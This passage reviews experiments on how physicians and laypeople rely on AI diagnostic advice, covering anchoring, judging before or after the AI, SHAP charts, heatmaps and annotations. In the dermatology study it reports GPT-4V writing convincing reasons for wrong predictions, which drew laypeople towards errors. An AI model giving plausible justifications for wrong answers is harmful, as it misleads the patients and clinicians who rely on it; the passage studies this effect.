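The personal offset accounts for people who tend to estimate high or low. The model doesn't require the two weights to add up to one, but they nearly did, with b₁ at 0.55 and b₂ at 0.44. If an expert gave two images the same first estimate and the AI's estimate was 10 points higher for one of them, the expert's final estimate for that image would be about 4.4 points higher. The weights were 0.57 for the expert and 0.41 for the AI without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it.

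The researchers treat b₂ as the strength of anchoring on the AI, but it is probably an overestimate. The experts looked at the tissue again in the second round, and their new estimates would correlate with the AI's even if they had never seen the AI's estimates, because both correlate with the truth.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the expert's first estimate, the expert's second estimate and the AI's estimate each equal the true value plus an independent error of the same size. With no influence from the AI at all, the regression would give

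b₁ = b₂ = V(truth) / (2 × V(truth) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the true values have a standard deviation of 25 points and the errors one of 15, both weights come out at 625 / 1475 = 0.42. This exaggerates the problem, because an expert who misreads an image once will tend to misread it the same way again. If the expert's two errors correlate at 0.5, the AI's weight falls to about 0.21. That is still well above zero for advice nobody saw. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much to subtract, but the experiment did not include one.

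The increase under time pressure is hard to interpret for the same reason. A countdown makes the first estimate less accurate, so it predicts the final estimate less well, which shifts weight to the AI's number in the regression. The bounded weight of advice rose too, from 0.48 to 0.54, but it also rises when people are less consistent between rounds.

If the experts did rely more on the AI when rushed, this was not necessarily a bias. Their own estimates were worse under the countdown, and people should give advice more weight as their own errors grow. The cases where the AI's advice was poor are better evidence of a bias, because the experts still moved their estimates towards that advice, though less than they did towards good advice.

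More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The bounded weight fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, over 15), so it was about 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced, which had only two participants. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence while using the AI increases reliance. It seems at least as likely that relying on the AI increases confidence, since agreeing with a machine may make people feel sure.

 

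### A wrong label and sixty patients

The pathologists never found out which of the AI's estimates were wrong, but the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) had the chance to learn when their AI was wrong. The researchers used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who reported working as doctors, and analysed data from 105 of them in a first experiment and 118 in a second.

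Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, all with the same invented disease. The only information about each patient was an AI's label, either highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

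In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was the difference, 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Share treated | Mean rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "slightly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
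| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "slightly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the label look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. Counting recoveries would therefore have seemed to confirm the AI's label. To discover the error, physicians had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients recovered under either label, so recovery counts no longer supported the AI, but the ratings still differed by 20 points.

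The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, about the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by that percentage without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. They also left few of these patients untreated, about three of 30 in the first experiment and six or seven in the second, so they had few untreated cases for comparison.

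Trying the drug mainly where the label predicts success is a form of confirmation bias, which Vinas and colleagues list among the likely causes, along with automation bias. Physicians who treated more of the "slightly sensitive" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them. That fits the explanation, although physicians who already believed in the drug would also have used it more.

Some of this behaviour was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification can be sensible in those conditions, and that their results cannot fully separate bias from justified deference. Chance also made it harder to learn that the drug was useless, because with about 17 treated patients in the less favoured group, the recovery rate a physician saw would often be ten percentage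 points off, but neither this nor the physicians' lack of information justifies rating the drug at 68.

It is unclear how much the AI itself mattered, because there was no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human source, or one that saw no labels. The same team had found a similar pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability did not predict how closely they followed the labels. Similarly, the sceptics in Pavia still agreed with most predictions.

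### Four kinds of output in two orders

Vinas and colleagues showed the label before every treatment decision, so they tested only an AI-first design, which they describe as the most common arrangement in practice. Physicians may not prefer this order. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study from 2022, some physicians who had tried a decision support system used its recommendation as their starting point. One said "it immediately gives me a direction in which I think". A large proportion preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question that assessment.

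*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) examined the order of human and AI judgements in medical imaging. In a 2026 interview with the managed-care journal AJMC, the researcher Bernstein said his team's work had shown that incorrect AI output can lead radiologists to make errors they did not make without AI.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied both the order and the kind of output in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

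The main experiment with clinicians involved 153 primary care physicians, who had six years' experience on average. Each saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune cells in the skin. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI would be correct on about 79% of them.

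They randomly assigned each physician to one of four outputs:

- the prediction with a confidence figure
- the prediction with a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to it
- the prediction with similar images that carried the same diagnosis
- the prediction with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that handles images and text

The similar images always matched the predicted diagnosis, so they could only support it. A separate image model made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

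The researchers also randomly assigned the order. In the human-first groups, physicians diagnosed each image alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their diagnosis. In the AI-first groups, they saw the image and the output together, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the output hidden. Everyone made two decisions per image, which kept the effort similar across the groups.

### What the physicians did with the output

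Without the AI, physicians put the correct disease first for 11.5% of images and included it among their three diagnoses for 16.1%. AI assistance raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, to about 33% and 60%.

The prediction with only a confidence figure improved first diagnoses the most, by about 26 points. GPT-4V's explanations improved them the least, by about 18, and the other two outputs fell in between. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did, but the 8-point gap over GPT-4V's explanations could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the explanations to 4 points better. The experiment gives no sign that explanations made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did, but it does not establish that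 they made them less accurate.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the outputs. Xu and colleagues call this resilience and attribute it to expertise. At least part of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that physicians who are right about only one image in nine have very little accuracy to lose. Their score stays the same if they replace a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, or if the AI repeats their own mistake and falsely confirms it. Measuring resilience would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers.

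The comparison with 320 medical students is more helpful because the students did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinical knowledge protects against bad advice, since physicians can check an explanation against what they already know.

Their measure of reliance has a weakness. They called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct. A physician who ignored the AI could easily meet that definition by misjudging the few images the AI got wrong. With two such images and an 11.5% chance of getting each right, the probability of missing both is 0.885², or 78%. The finding that deferential physicians had performed worse on their own is therefore partly a product of the definition.

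One apparent benefit of GPT-4V's explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. The match held even when the prediction was wrong, while the other outputs made it worse. This could be valuable because physicians who are unsure when they are likely to be wrong know when to ask a colleague. However, it is one result among many comparisons and needs to be replicated.

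### Laypeople had an easier task and more to lose

The 623 laypeople instead decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The laypeople's accuracy was 69.7% alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each output.

| Output | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
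| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| GPT-4V explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia DBMI gives the same figures, about 13% and 21%, for the published article. Written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, which helped them overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 4.8 points on images the AI got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on images it got wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the explanations would stop helping overall once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

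In one case, the AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation described the mole as having textbook signs of melanoma, such as one half differing in shape from the other. The mole did partly have this feature, which made the wrong diagnosis plausible. When dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, laypeople followed correct predictions more readily with GPT-4V's text than with heatmaps or similar images.

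The contrast between the groups cannot be attributed to expertise alone, because their tasks also differed. Laypeople chose between two answers and started at 70% accuracy, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more than that of physicians, who had to name a disease and started at 11.5%. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Did the order matter?

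In the first round, the AI-first groups were more accurate, as expected, since only they had the AI's help. By the second round, the difference had disappeared. Physicians' accuracy differed by 2 percentage points between the two orders, with a confidence interval from 9 points in favor of one order to 5 points in favor of the other.

The evidence for stronger anchoring comes from the share of deferential participants. Among laypeople, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with GPT-4V's explanations. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each had about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. Random assignment should balance skill between the two orders, but the groups were far too small for such a crude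 measure to be reliable.

The experiment found no gain in final accuracy from having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, so Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "clear evidence" for that order. The direction of the result does agree with what anchoring predicts, so a designer might still reasonably choose that order.

### What judging first might cost

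If physicians defend a recorded diagnosis more stubbornly, as Rosenbacke's commitment bias implies, they will reject more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which of them is right more often when physician and AI disagree.

Suppose judging first makes physicians less likely to switch to the AI's answer by the same amount whether the AI is right or wrong. The effect on accuracy is then

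loss of accuracy = reduction in switching × (AI's accuracy − physician's accuracy)

Switching to the AI's answer changes the score only when either the clinician or the AI is right and the other is wrong. In Wies and colleagues' published melanoma count, the clinicians' initial diagnoses were correct in 999 of 1,508 decisions and the AI's in 1,212. If the clinicians had switched 10 percentage points less often, they would have kept about 15 more correct diagnoses and about 36 more wrong ones, a net loss of about 21 correct diagnoses.

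So resisting advice regardless of whether it is right is harmful when the AI is more accurate than the physician. To improve accuracy in that study, judging first would have had to reduce switching to wrong advice about two and a half times as much as switching to right advice. This could happen if assessing the patient independently gives the physician a good reason, such as the breathless woman's old BNP results, to reject wrong advice.

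None of the experiments described here measured whether recording a diagnosis increases attachment to it. Rosenbacke, like Rosbach and colleagues, had every participant judge first, so neither study had a comparison group. Xu and colleagues varied the order, but they compared only accuracy and deference. Judging first could weaken the AI's influence and strengthen attachment to one's own diagnosis, and these effects could cancel out in the final accuracy. They found no difference, which could mean that neither effect occurred or that the two were about equal.

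With the AI's help, physicians in the study included the correct disease among their three diagnoses far more often than they put it first. They may have been attached to their own preferred diagnosis and kept it at the top when they added the AI's suggestion, or they may have been cautious about a system they had never used.

Researchers could directly test whether writing down a diagnosis makes physicians attached to it. They would give two groups of physicians the same time with each patient before showing them the AI's prediction, and ask one group to write down a diagnosis and the other only to think about the case. If writing causes attachment, the first group should reject more of the AI's advice, including correct advice. Learning the second group's initial opinions without making them commit would be difficult, but researchers could compare how often each group's final diagnosis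 agreed with the AI's. Zewe describes another option, in which the physician gives a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

### How mock jurors see the order

Judging first may also affect how others assign blame. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a study in which Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. About 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading. The study appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, according to Penn State, where one of its authors works.

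Jurors may have seen the single reading as passive deference to the machine, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests.

 

Bernstein and colleagues also expect double reading to prevent anchoring and improve diagnosis, but to take more time per scan. This is theory, because their experiment measured only how jurors judged the radiologist. An earlier experiment suggested that jurors also blame radiologists less when they know the AI's error rate.

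Mock jurors' verdicts on a short case cannot predict what a court would decide. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses an abnormality. A written first reading might even count against her if it showed that she saw the abnormality but dropped the finding because the AI had not flagged it.

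## Feature attributions

The explanation shown with an AI prediction is likely to be a feature attribution, whether the physician sees it before or after making their own judgment. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images, and 37 used attributions. For laboratory values and symptoms, a common form is the SHAP bar chart, which the clinicians in Pavia preferred and could read in about 17 seconds. To interpret the chart correctly, a physician has to know what the bars measure.

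### How SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs

SHAP compares the prediction for this patient with the prediction for a reference patient, such as one with a normal BNP and normal ankles. It divides the difference among the items in the patient's data, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose the hospital's model gives the breathless woman these probabilities of heart failure, depending on which of her values one enters:

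| BNP | Ankles | Probability of heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 0.30 |
| Hers | Reference | 0.65 |
| Reference | Hers | 0.45 |
| Hers | Hers | 0.78 |

Her BNP and her swollen ankles together raise the probability by 0.48. How much of that each one contributes depends on the order in which one enters them. Entering the BNP first raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.65, and entering it second raises it from 0.45 to 0.78. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

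BNP = ½ × (0.65 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.78 − 0.45) = 0.34

swelling = ½ × (0.45 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.78 − 0.65) = 0.14

The two scores add up to 0.48, so they account for the whole difference between this patient and the reference patient. For any number of inputs n, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and all the others have their reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the model's output from adding input i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

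The number of sets doubles with each added input. Calculating the scores exactly for a model with 20 inputs would require more than a million versions of the patient, so SHAP software usually estimates them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

The developer's choice of reference values can change the chart greatly. Suppose the reference for BNP were this woman's own usual level instead of a normal one. Her BNP today is no higher than usual, so the starting probability would be 0.65, the BNP would score zero and the swelling would score 0.13. The model and its prediction would be the same, but the chart would now show her physician that her BNP is at its usual level. Developers rarely have a personal baseline for every test, and SHAP software typically compares the patient with a sample of other people.

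### A chart that supports the wrong diagnosis

The woman's fever pushed the prediction away from heart failure. Suppose the hospital instead uses a cruder model that takes her temperature as an input but doesn't use it. Changing the temperature from normal to hers never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. Every difference in the formula is therefore zero, so the fever scores zero. The other two scores stay at 0.34 and 0.14.

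Her physician then sees a long bar for BNP, a shorter one for swelling and nothing for fever. Both bars point towards heart failure and represent textbook signs of it. If the display includes only the most important inputs, as it did in the intensive-care simulation, fever may not be listed at all. The display therefore gives a physician who already suspects heart failure no evidence for pneumonia to discount.

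This makes the chart a poor summary of the patient, even though it describes the model accurately. The length of a bar measures how far an input moved the prediction, which can differ greatly from how much that input should influence a physician. Her BNP has the longest bar but is the least informative of the three findings, because hers is always high.

A careful reader could still learn something from the zero. If the physician sees it and knows that the model ignores temperature, she can add the fever to the model's estimate without counting it twice. Suppose fever is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients with heart failure, and that it varies independently of the other two findings within each disease. Then the odds of heart failure become

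(0.78 / 0.22) / 5 ≈ 0.71, or a probability of about 41%

That is enough to reverse the diagnosis, even before she checks the old BNP results, but only if she notices the missing bar and understands why it is missing. She would also need more than this one chart to know that the model always ignores temperature, because an input can score zero for one patient and still matter for another.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution cannot show that a prediction is right. Suppose a second woman has the same BNP, ankles and temperature but really does have heart failure. From the same data, the model produces the same 0.78 and the same bars, although the prediction is right for her and wrong for the first woman. An attribution helps to expose an error only if the physician has knowledge the model lacks, for example that an input is misleading for this patient or has nothing to do with the disease.

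### Heatmaps

For images, single pixels mean little to a physician, so developers usually present the attribution as a heatmap. Grad-CAM, the most common method in the review, appeared in 20 of the 51 studies. It works on neural networks whose layers contain many filters, each of which produces a map of where in the image it detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last such layer and calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the values in each map rose slightly. The average of that effect over a map becomes the map's weight:

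heatmap = max(0, weight₁ × map₁ + weight₂ × map₂ + …)

The software then stretches the result over the original image and colours it. In many networks the last layer has only 7 by 7 cells, so a smooth patch of colour on an X-ray may come from just 49 numbers.

The "max(0, …)" in the standard Grad-CAM formula replaces every negative value with zero, so an area that counted against the diagnosis looks the same on the heatmap as an area that made no difference. A SHAP chart can show evidence against the prediction when the model has used it.

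A heatmap also shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. Fluid from heart failure and pus from pneumonia can both whiten the lower part of a lung on an X-ray. If the breathless woman had an X-ray and the heatmap marked that area, a physician could read the heatmap as support for either disease.

### A heatmap on the wrong part of the body

Feature attributions ought to make some errors easier to spot. If a model diagnoses a lung disease from the patient's bones, a heatmap highlighting the bones should make a physician suspicious. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI software in healthcare, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

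Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues tested this hope in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed cases of respiratory failure based on real X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. An AI model rated whether the patient had each disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

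Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. This favours the heatmaps, but the 1.5-point difference is small enough that chance could well explain it.

For other cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density. With the biased models, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points to about 62%, and the heatmaps did not help them recover from the drop. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, although the patient's heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs.

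This mistake should have been easy to spot from the attribution, because bone density is not evidence of pneumonia. The breathless woman's physician would have a harder time, because BNP is a sensible input for a heart failure model. Clinicians who miss the bone density error would probably also miss an error involving BNP.

One possible reason the heatmaps didn't help is that these clinicians had to work out what they meant. Jabbour points out that a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Someone looking at a coloured spine has to know that the colours mark what the model used, realise that bone can reveal age, and then conclude that the model is basing its prediction on age. A bar chart with a long bar labelled "age" would skip most of those steps. The trial is therefore strong evidence about heatmaps but weaker evidence about SHAP charts.

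Because the trial measured average accuracy, it also cannot show whether the biased models misled clinicians through anchoring or through confirmation bias.

An experiment with 92 radiologists reached a similar result for breast X-rays. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions in 2023 and found that heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on incorrect AI suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand, but this also means that a faulty heatmap algorithm cannot be the reason the heatmaps failed to help.

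Specialists sometimes object to bad heatmaps. Gulum and colleagues (2024) asked ten radiologists about attribution maps for prostate scans, and the radiologists rated them poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. But a low rating protects the patient only if the radiologist also rejects the prediction that comes with the heatmap, which is harder to do.

### What a heatmap adds to the prediction

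Many studies compare clinicians who have no AI with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation. If the second group does better, the prediction alone may have caused the improvement. Jin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by adding the prediction and the explanation one at a time.

The study's 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. They judged each scan alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each part of the image and averages the result over several copies with random noise added. Accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

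If all 35 neurosurgeons read all 25 scans, there were 875 readings, and the last increase of 0.8 points amounts to about seven of them. The neurosurgeons changed some answers after seeing the heatmaps, but 31% of the changes were for the worse. If every change turned a wrong grade into a right one or the reverse, a net gain of seven implies only about 18 changes, roughly 12 good and 6 bad. So the heatmaps had little effect mostly because the neurosurgeons rarely changed their answers.

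The fixed order may have contributed to that. Each neurosurgeon had already accepted or rejected the prediction before seeing the heatmap, and may have been reluctant to reconsider. Showing the heatmap with the prediction might have given it more influence, for better or worse. The dermatology experiment did show them together, and the heatmap still gave physicians no clear advantage over the prediction alone.

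Other reader studies are no more encouraging. Natali and colleagues (2023) added coloured heatmaps to AI predictions for 16 orthopaedists and found no improvement in accuracy. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians explanations of a breast cancer model at three increasing levels of detail: a confidence score, a map of the tumour's location, and an enhanced map with confidence figures. Clinicians were most accurate with the simplest display. The more detailed ones were harder to understand and did not increase trust.

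Carlile and colleagues (2020) tried heatmaps in a working emergency department early in the pandemic. Their system analysed chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia and showed 45 physicians its prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap while they treated patients. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the model was highly accurate but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

The physicians may have changed few diagnoses because they already agreed with an accurate model in most cases, not because they ignored it. Agreement may also have made them more confident, which would be harmless when both were right but would be false confirmation when both were wrong. Neither effect can be detected by counting changed diagnoses.

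Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better results with a live system that used Grad-CAM to help clinicians grade narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck. Diagnosis improved significantly across three centres. As in many of these studies, the improvement is for the system as a whole, and the prediction may account for most of it, rather than the explanation.

### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

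Explanations can have a much larger effect on how far people move towards advice than heatmaps had on the neurosurgeons' accuracy. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) measured this movement as the weight of advice, using data from 28 health workers recruited through Prolific. Only five were doctors, and 20 were nurses.

Each participant read a patient's medical history and estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. The AI then predicted a heart attack, which the researchers counted as advice that the chance was 100%, and the participant gave a second estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, once with an explanation and once without, in random order.

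The explanation combined two forms. The screen showed each past diagnosis as a dot. Blue dots marked the diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, which is a feature attribution. Yellow dots marked diagnoses that were missing from the history and would have changed the prediction, which is closer to a counterfactual rule. A short written summary accompanied the dots. The experiment cannot show which of these parts had an effect.

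The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it, a statistically significant difference despite the small sample. At least half of the participants did not change their estimates when they saw only the prediction. With the explanation, a participant who started at 40% and had the median weight would have ended at about 59%.

Moving further towards the AI's advice was good in this experiment, because the AI was right about every patient. The researchers chose only such patients so that accuracy would not complicate the comparison. But without any wrong advice, the experiment cannot show whether participants moved because the explanation gave them good grounds or because any explanation would have made the advice more persuasive. If they would have moved just as far towards wrong advice, the explanation strengthened anchoring on the AI. Panigutti and colleagues mention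 automation bias as a possible interpretation.

Participants' comments on the explanation make that reading more plausible. Over half had asked for an explanation after seeing the prediction alone, but most found the one they got unsatisfying. A 24-year-old doctor complained that the screen showed too much information and that deciding became a "lengthy and arduous process". Participants moved towards the advice of the system that gave explanations, even though they did not report more trust in it and their confidence in their estimates did not rise more with it.

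The measure has two weaknesses in this study. Panigutti and colleagues counted how much each estimate changed but ignored the direction, so someone who lowered an estimate after the AI predicted a heart attack would also count as having taken the advice. They also had to exclude two participants who started at 100%, because the weight is undefined when the first estimate already matches the AI's.

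*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing the output of a decision support system. The output came in three versions, each with six cases: the result only, the result with SHAP, and the result with an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with the clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP. Those who accepted more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

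This suggests that physicians respond more to medical reasons than to scores. For the breathless woman, SHAP would give "BNP +0.34". A clinical explanation might add that a high BNP and swollen ankles suggest fluid overload from a failing heart. That explanation is medically sound and easier to use than the number, but it supports the wrong diagnosis. A study that measures only whether physicians accept the system's advice cannot show whether they are using the system better or relying on it too much.

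### Annotations and the cost of ignoring good advice

The case for visual explanations is strongest when physicians would otherwise reject correct advice, a problem researchers call underreliance. An AI system that finds a small brain bleed doesn't help if the physician can't see the bleed and dismisses the finding.

In the studies that follow, the explanation was an annotation, a mark on the image that accompanies the AI's finding. An annotation looks like a heatmap, but a heatmap shows which areas influenced the model, even if they have nothing to do with the disease. An annotation can instead mark the supposed abnormality, so a physician can look there and check whether the patient has it.

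Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians X-rays with diagnostic advice that was always correct. Annotated advice helped physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays, which makes sense because a physician who doesn't know where to look gains the most from a mark in the right place. The experiment did not test the effect of marks in the wrong place.

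A later experiment on brain scans did include wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested how 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Every participant reviewed the same 50 cases in three sessions, with the order randomised. In each session, a case came with no AI, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and annotations. This design is much stronger than most in the field because it separates the effect of the annotations from that of the prediction and includes a comparison without AI.

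Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and they rejected correct advice mostly when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced this underreliance. They also improved performance and confidence, especially for difficult cases with a bleed.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026. Yesil (2026) summarises that version in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* and adds that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were novices (other physicians and trainees). The AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If someone were right 80% of the time without AI, that would raise their accuracy to about 88%.

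The figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so part of the gain must come from the prediction rather than the annotations. It also covers only cases in which the AI was right. To judge whether annotations are safe, a physician needs the same figure for wrong advice, because a mark on a harmless shadow might persuade someone that it is a bleed.

The finding that underreliance did more harm also depends on how often the AI was right. With 50 scans and an accuracy of 80%, a participant gets 40 correct pieces of advice and 10 wrong ones. A participant who rejects 10% of the correct advice and accepts 30% of the wrong advice makes four errors through underreliance and three through overreliance, despite being three times as likely to mishandle wrong advice as correct advice. With a less accurate system, overreliance would cause a larger share of the errors.

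Still, the problem extends beyond brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. Participants judged each case before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average. They failed to use good advice more often than they misused bad advice, and those failures did more harm. A display that made physicians more sceptical of all advice would have made these results worse.

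Annotations did not clearly save time either. According to Yesil, participants were 1.8 seconds faster per scan with correct annotated advice than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If they spent the time checking the marked area, that is probably desirable.

### Liking an explanation and being safer with it

Clinicians usually like explanations, and most studies measure only whether they do. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the studies in their review by outcome. The table includes only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

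| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, which is the outcome closest to anchoring and confirmation bias. Only six of 51 studies tested it explicitly. Trust rose in 24 of 33 studies, but more trust is an improvement only if clinicians place it in correct predictions.

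Cabitza and colleagues obtained the two positive safety results using unusual designs. One showed clinicians similar cases, and the other showed them reasons for and against a diagnosis. Neither study tested whether an ordinary heatmap protects anyone. The mixed result comes from a study that compared attribute scores with prototypes, and the study with 16 orthopaedists found no effect.

One of the two negative results is weaker than the review by Ud Din and colleagues suggests. In the Pavia study, compliance was 86% across all predictions, right and wrong, but the review cites this figure as compliance "even on deliberately misclassified cases". The study also had no comparison group without explanations. The other negative result, from the 28 clinicians who assessed breast cancer cases, is better evidence because that study compared simpler displays with more detailed ones.

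The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions may also overstate the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive result, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the AI's prediction, before anyone had seen a heatmap. Other studies in that row of the table may have the same problem.

Ratings of understanding may also be too high. One study in the review tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of AI output and found that they often understood less than they thought. A physician who misreads a SHAP bar as the strength of the medical evidence would probably call the chart clear, and would have no reason to ask for help.

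The studies were mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. None of the studies followed clinicians over time, so it is unknown whether clinicians learn when to distrust an attribution or just stop looking at it. The total of 861 clinicians appears to include 118 people the reviewers describe as non-experts, from an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022). Without them the total is 743. Much of the review's evidence that counterfactual explanations work better than heatmaps also comes from these 118 people.

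## Counterfactual rules

A chart of feature scores shows the breathless woman's physician that BNP pushed the model towards heart failure more than the swollen ankles did. The chart doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same diagnosis without one of these findings, but counterfactual rules do.

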